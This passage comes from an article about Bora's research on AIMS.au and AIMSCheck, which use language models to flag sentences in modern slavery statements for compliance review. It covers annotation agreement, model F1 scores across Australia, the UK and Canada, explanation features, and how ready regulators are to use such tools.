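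For the three simplest questions (approval, signature and reporting company), one annotator read each of 5,670 statements. The team had about 1,000 of these annotated again after finding patterns of errors. For the other eight questions, two annotators worked independently on each of 4,657 statements, and a third made corrections if the first two disagreed too much. The team left out statements of 15 pages or more from this stage to save time and money.

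Trained members of the research team labelled another 100 statements. One expert labelled 50, which the team used to choose between versions of each model. Three experts labelled the other 50 together for the final tests. The published scores for Australia are therefore based on 50 statements, or about 7,000 sentences.

### How far the annotators agreed

The two annotators' selections overlapped by 0.73 on average, meaning that both picked roughly 73% of the sentences that at least one of them picked. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.74.

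Agreement was lowest on what companies do to reduce their risks, at 0.53, and highest on consultation, at 0.94. Remediation scored 0.93, but its kappa was only 0.77. Many statements contain nothing about remediation, so the annotators probably often agreed because neither selected anything.

Bora and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators is an imperfect guide to quality, because they found statements with good agreement scores where annotators had missed a lot of relevant text. Omissions were the main type of error, so for training the team counted a sentence as relevant if either annotator had picked it.

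Some labelling rules also made the task simpler than the law. The Act asks about actions by the company and the businesses it owns or controls, but the team accepted sentences that seemed to cover the company alone. Annotators could not follow links or look anything up, so they could not always tell whether the right body had approved a statement. They also treated past actions and future plans alike, which makes it harder to judge whether a company met the requirements for a particular year.

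### Prompted and fine-tuned models

The team tested language models in two ways. In prompting, they gave a model a definition of the criterion and a sentence, and the model output yes or no. In fine-tuning, they first trained the model further on the labelled sentences. They tested most models both on single sentences and on sentences with up to 100 words of surrounding text.

The table gives the average F1 score over the eleven questions. "3B" and "7B" are the models' approximate sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

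| Model | Method | Sentence alone | With surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted | 0.386 | 0.130 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 0.54 (corrected) | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Prompted | 0.156 | Not available |
| DistilBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.670 | 0.702 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 0.665 | 0.718 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Fine-tuned | 0.598 | Not available |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Fine-tuned | 0.694 | 0.721 |

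The paper gives 0.439 for GPT-4o on single sentences, but the eleven scores listed above it average 0.54, so 0.439 is probably a typing error. If so, surrounding text helped GPT-4o much less than the paper suggests.

Good labels still mattered more than size for these models. BERT, a 2018 model with only 109 million parameters, beat GPT-4o once the team had trained it on the labelled sentences. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2's score on single sentences from 0.156 to 0.694.

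Even the best score, 0.721, is too low for a regulator to rely on the model without checking its results. If false alarms and missed sentences were equally common, the model would miss about 28 of every 100 relevant sentences, and about 28 of every 100 sentences it flagged would be irrelevant. It did best on formalities, scoring 0.932 on approval. It scored only 0.500 on how companies assess whether their actions work, which is arguably more important than approval, and 0.615 on remediation.

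All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Much stronger ones are now available, and they might do much better with a prompt alone.

The models were also limited to finding relevant sentences. Deciding whether a company has complied is a separate step, and there is no agreed threshold for how much evidence is enough. The annotators answered "yes" for a whole statement as soon as they found anything relevant in it, so the team did not use those answers in its experiments.

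### Testing the models on British and Canadian statements

Bora, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *AIMSCheck*, built a review system around these models and tested whether they would work under other countries' laws. The system gives a human reviewer three kinds of help:

- **Relevant sentences.** A fine-tuned model marks which criteria each sentence addresses.
- **Influential words.** A method called SHAP estimates how much each word affected the model's answer by comparing its predictions with and without that word. The system then colours the words that pushed the answer towards yes or no.
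- **Evidence status.** The system sorts relevant sentences into actions that the company has taken, plans for the future, and admissions that it has done nothing.

The evidence status matters because a sentence can be relevant even if it admits that a company has not acted. One company in the paper writes that it "does not currently provide training to employees" on forced labour but intends to do so later. Both points belong under the criterion on reducing risk, so if the system only marked relevant sentences, this company could look much like one that already trains its staff.

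For the test, an expert labelled 50 British and 50 Canadian statements. The team dropped two questions specific to the Australian law, which left nine. The next table gives average F1 scores for models given up to 100 words of surrounding text.

| Model | Australia | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), fine-tuned | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.686 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.719 | 0.700 | 0.669 |
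| GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, with examples | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.601 | 0.582 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.548 | 0.550 | 0.505 |

Although the models were trained only on Australian statements, their scores fell only slightly. (Llama's nine scores for Canada average 0.70, a little below the 0.719 in the paper.) This is encouraging for countries that can't afford to label thousands of their own statements. But the test was small, and the team had excluded statements of more than 200 sentences. DeepSeek-R1's scores may also be too low, because the team ran a heavily compressed version.

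Contrary to the averages, GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama model on what companies do to reduce their risks, for both Australian statements (0.698 to 0.669) and British ones (0.714 to 0.646). Fine-tuning helped most on more clear-cut matters, such as signatures and supply chains.

GPT-4o flagged too many sentences, including one about a board approving a human rights policy, which it misclassified as approval of the statement. Llama flagged sentences less readily and missed relevant ones. Both models often missed negative statements, such as a company's report that it had found no child labour and so had taken no remedial action.

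### How useful the explanations are

There is less evidence for the other two features. Bora and colleagues looked at a few SHAP plots, which often highlighted sensible keywords, but they acknowledge that the plots can be hard to interpret.

The software used simple tools to determine evidence status. It identified plans by checking verb tenses and phrases such as "aim to", and admissions of inaction by using an existing language model without further training. Scores for both tasks ranged from 58% to 68% on macro-F1, which averages the scores for "yes" and "no" sentences. Plans and admissions are rare, so a program that always answered "no" would score nearly 50%.

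The model's probabilities may be more useful. When the fine-tuned Llama model gave a high probability, it was usually right about as often as that probability implied, so reviewers could spend more of their time on sentences with less certain predictions. The paper doesn't report a test of whether reviewers worked faster or made better decisions with the system.

The team also used the model to look for patterns in the 50 British statements. Industrial and infrastructure companies seemed less open about their risks than others, and small companies that reported without being required to described their risks more often than large ones. Each group had so few statements that these patterns are better read as a demonstration of what the tool could do on a full register.

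Researchers at Mila have since tried to produce explanations that are easier to check. In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) used AIMS.au to train a small model to justify each answer using written rules. A second model scored these justifications during training. In a preference study, people judged the results closer to the law's rules.

The new model averaged 0.639 across nine criteria, higher than GPT-4o in the same tests. The criteria appear to be the ones in *AIMSCheck*, where the fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.738 on Australian statements. If so, the new model is less accurate than the Llama model, but its clearer reasons could still make it the better choice for a reviewer who has to defend a decision.

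### Human review and regulators' readiness

Bora and her co-authors consistently argue that a person should make the final decision, because a wrong answer could damage the reputation of a compliant company or let a non-compliant one escape scrutiny. They also want anyone who uses the system at scale to have clear lines of responsibility and a quick way to correct errors. These safeguards seem right given the scores, although a reviewer who checks only the flagged sentences will not notice what the model missed.

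Mistakes may soon have more serious consequences, because Australia's government has proposed civil penalties for companies that break the existing reporting rules (according to the law firm Allens' *Keeping up with human rights due diligence in 2026*, 2026). The government has also updated its guidance on those rules. The labels in AIMS.au follow older guidance and cover statements from 2019 to 2023, so a regulator would need to check that they still fit.

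The team has released its datasets, labelling instructions, prompts and trained models under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Campaigners can therefore run the same checks as a government. Companies can find out how the models will classify their statements, which also makes it easier for them to tailor their wording to the models.

Another position is that governments have to prepare before using AI to assess compliance. Mila describes an "AI readiness mapping" that examines how prepared different reporting laws are for this use of AI and makes recommendations to the governments that enforce them. Its detailed findings do not seem to be public yet.

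That preparation includes readable files, which Bora had asked for at the 2023 roundtable. The two papers suggest that it also requires more reliable information in the Australian register on whether a statement covers one company or several. A regulator would also have to decide how much evidence satisfies each criterion before it could use a model to judge statements.

A related study covers what reviewers might want to know beyond legal compliance. The researchers compared the Australian criteria with 13 published methods for assessing statements and found more than 466 metrics. They used the overlaps to suggest which questions matter most to academics and campaigners. This would help with a weakness of AIMS.au, where a sentence can count as relevant without being evidence of good practice.

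### Publication and use

In August 2026 Mila's project page still listed three papers as under review, without giving their titles. They may include the metrics study and the readiness study, neither of which seems to have been published. *Judging by the Rules* could be another, since it comes from Mila and uses the project's data, but Mila doesn't link it to the three. They may also include work on a smaller model that learned from four larger ones. Mila says this model runs seven to eight times faster and uses about a seventh of the energy.

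There is no public evidence that a regulator uses the tools. *AIMSCheck* names Australia's Attorney-General's Department, Britain's Home Office and Public Safety Canada as possible users. In October 2025 the organisers of a SciDataCon session in Brisbane planned to ask a speaker from the Australian department how hard it is to review thousands of statements by hand, and how technology might help. The speaker was unconfirmed when they wrote the programme, but the question suggests that the department had not yet adopted such a system.

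The project encouraged wider use mainly through an online hackathon from 10 to 17 September 2025. Fundación Pasos Libres, QUT and Mila led it, and IRCAI was a knowledge partner. Participants built tools from the project's open data and models, and the organisers planned to announce the winners at the Brisbane session. It is unclear whether any entry became a working product.

### Her part in the papers

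Bora is the first author of both papers, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the person who did the most work. Mengersen, her doctoral supervisor, is listed last, as supervisors often are. *AIMS.au* lists four authors between the two, Pierre-Luc St-Charles, Mirko Bronzi, Arsène Fansi Tchango and Bruno Rousseau, all from Mila. Bora is also the contact for the dataset.

*AIMSCheck* has nine authors and lists Bora and Akshatha Arodi of Mila as equal contributors. Arodi had helped with the final stages of *AIMS.au*. Neither paper gives more detail on who did what. Given her background in social science, Bora probably concentrated on the law, the labelling rules and the contacts with government, while her Mila colleagues probably did much of the model training.

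She may also have labelled the British and Canadian statements. *AIMSCheck* credits this work to a single expert in modern slavery reporting who knew all three countries' laws, and Bora is the most obvious candidate among the authors. A second expert checked 140 samples and agreed well with the first (kappa of 0.776). The second expert had also helped write the labelling rules, so the check would not reveal a problem with the rules.

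Bora was project lead of AIMS, and others helped her run it. She and her colleagues thank Joumana Ghosn for guidance on the research plan and labelling rules, and three others, including Mila's Jérôme Solis and Benjamin Prud'homme, for setting up and overseeing the project. By November 2025, other researchers at Mila were already building on her dataset in *Judging by the Rules*, which she did not co-author.
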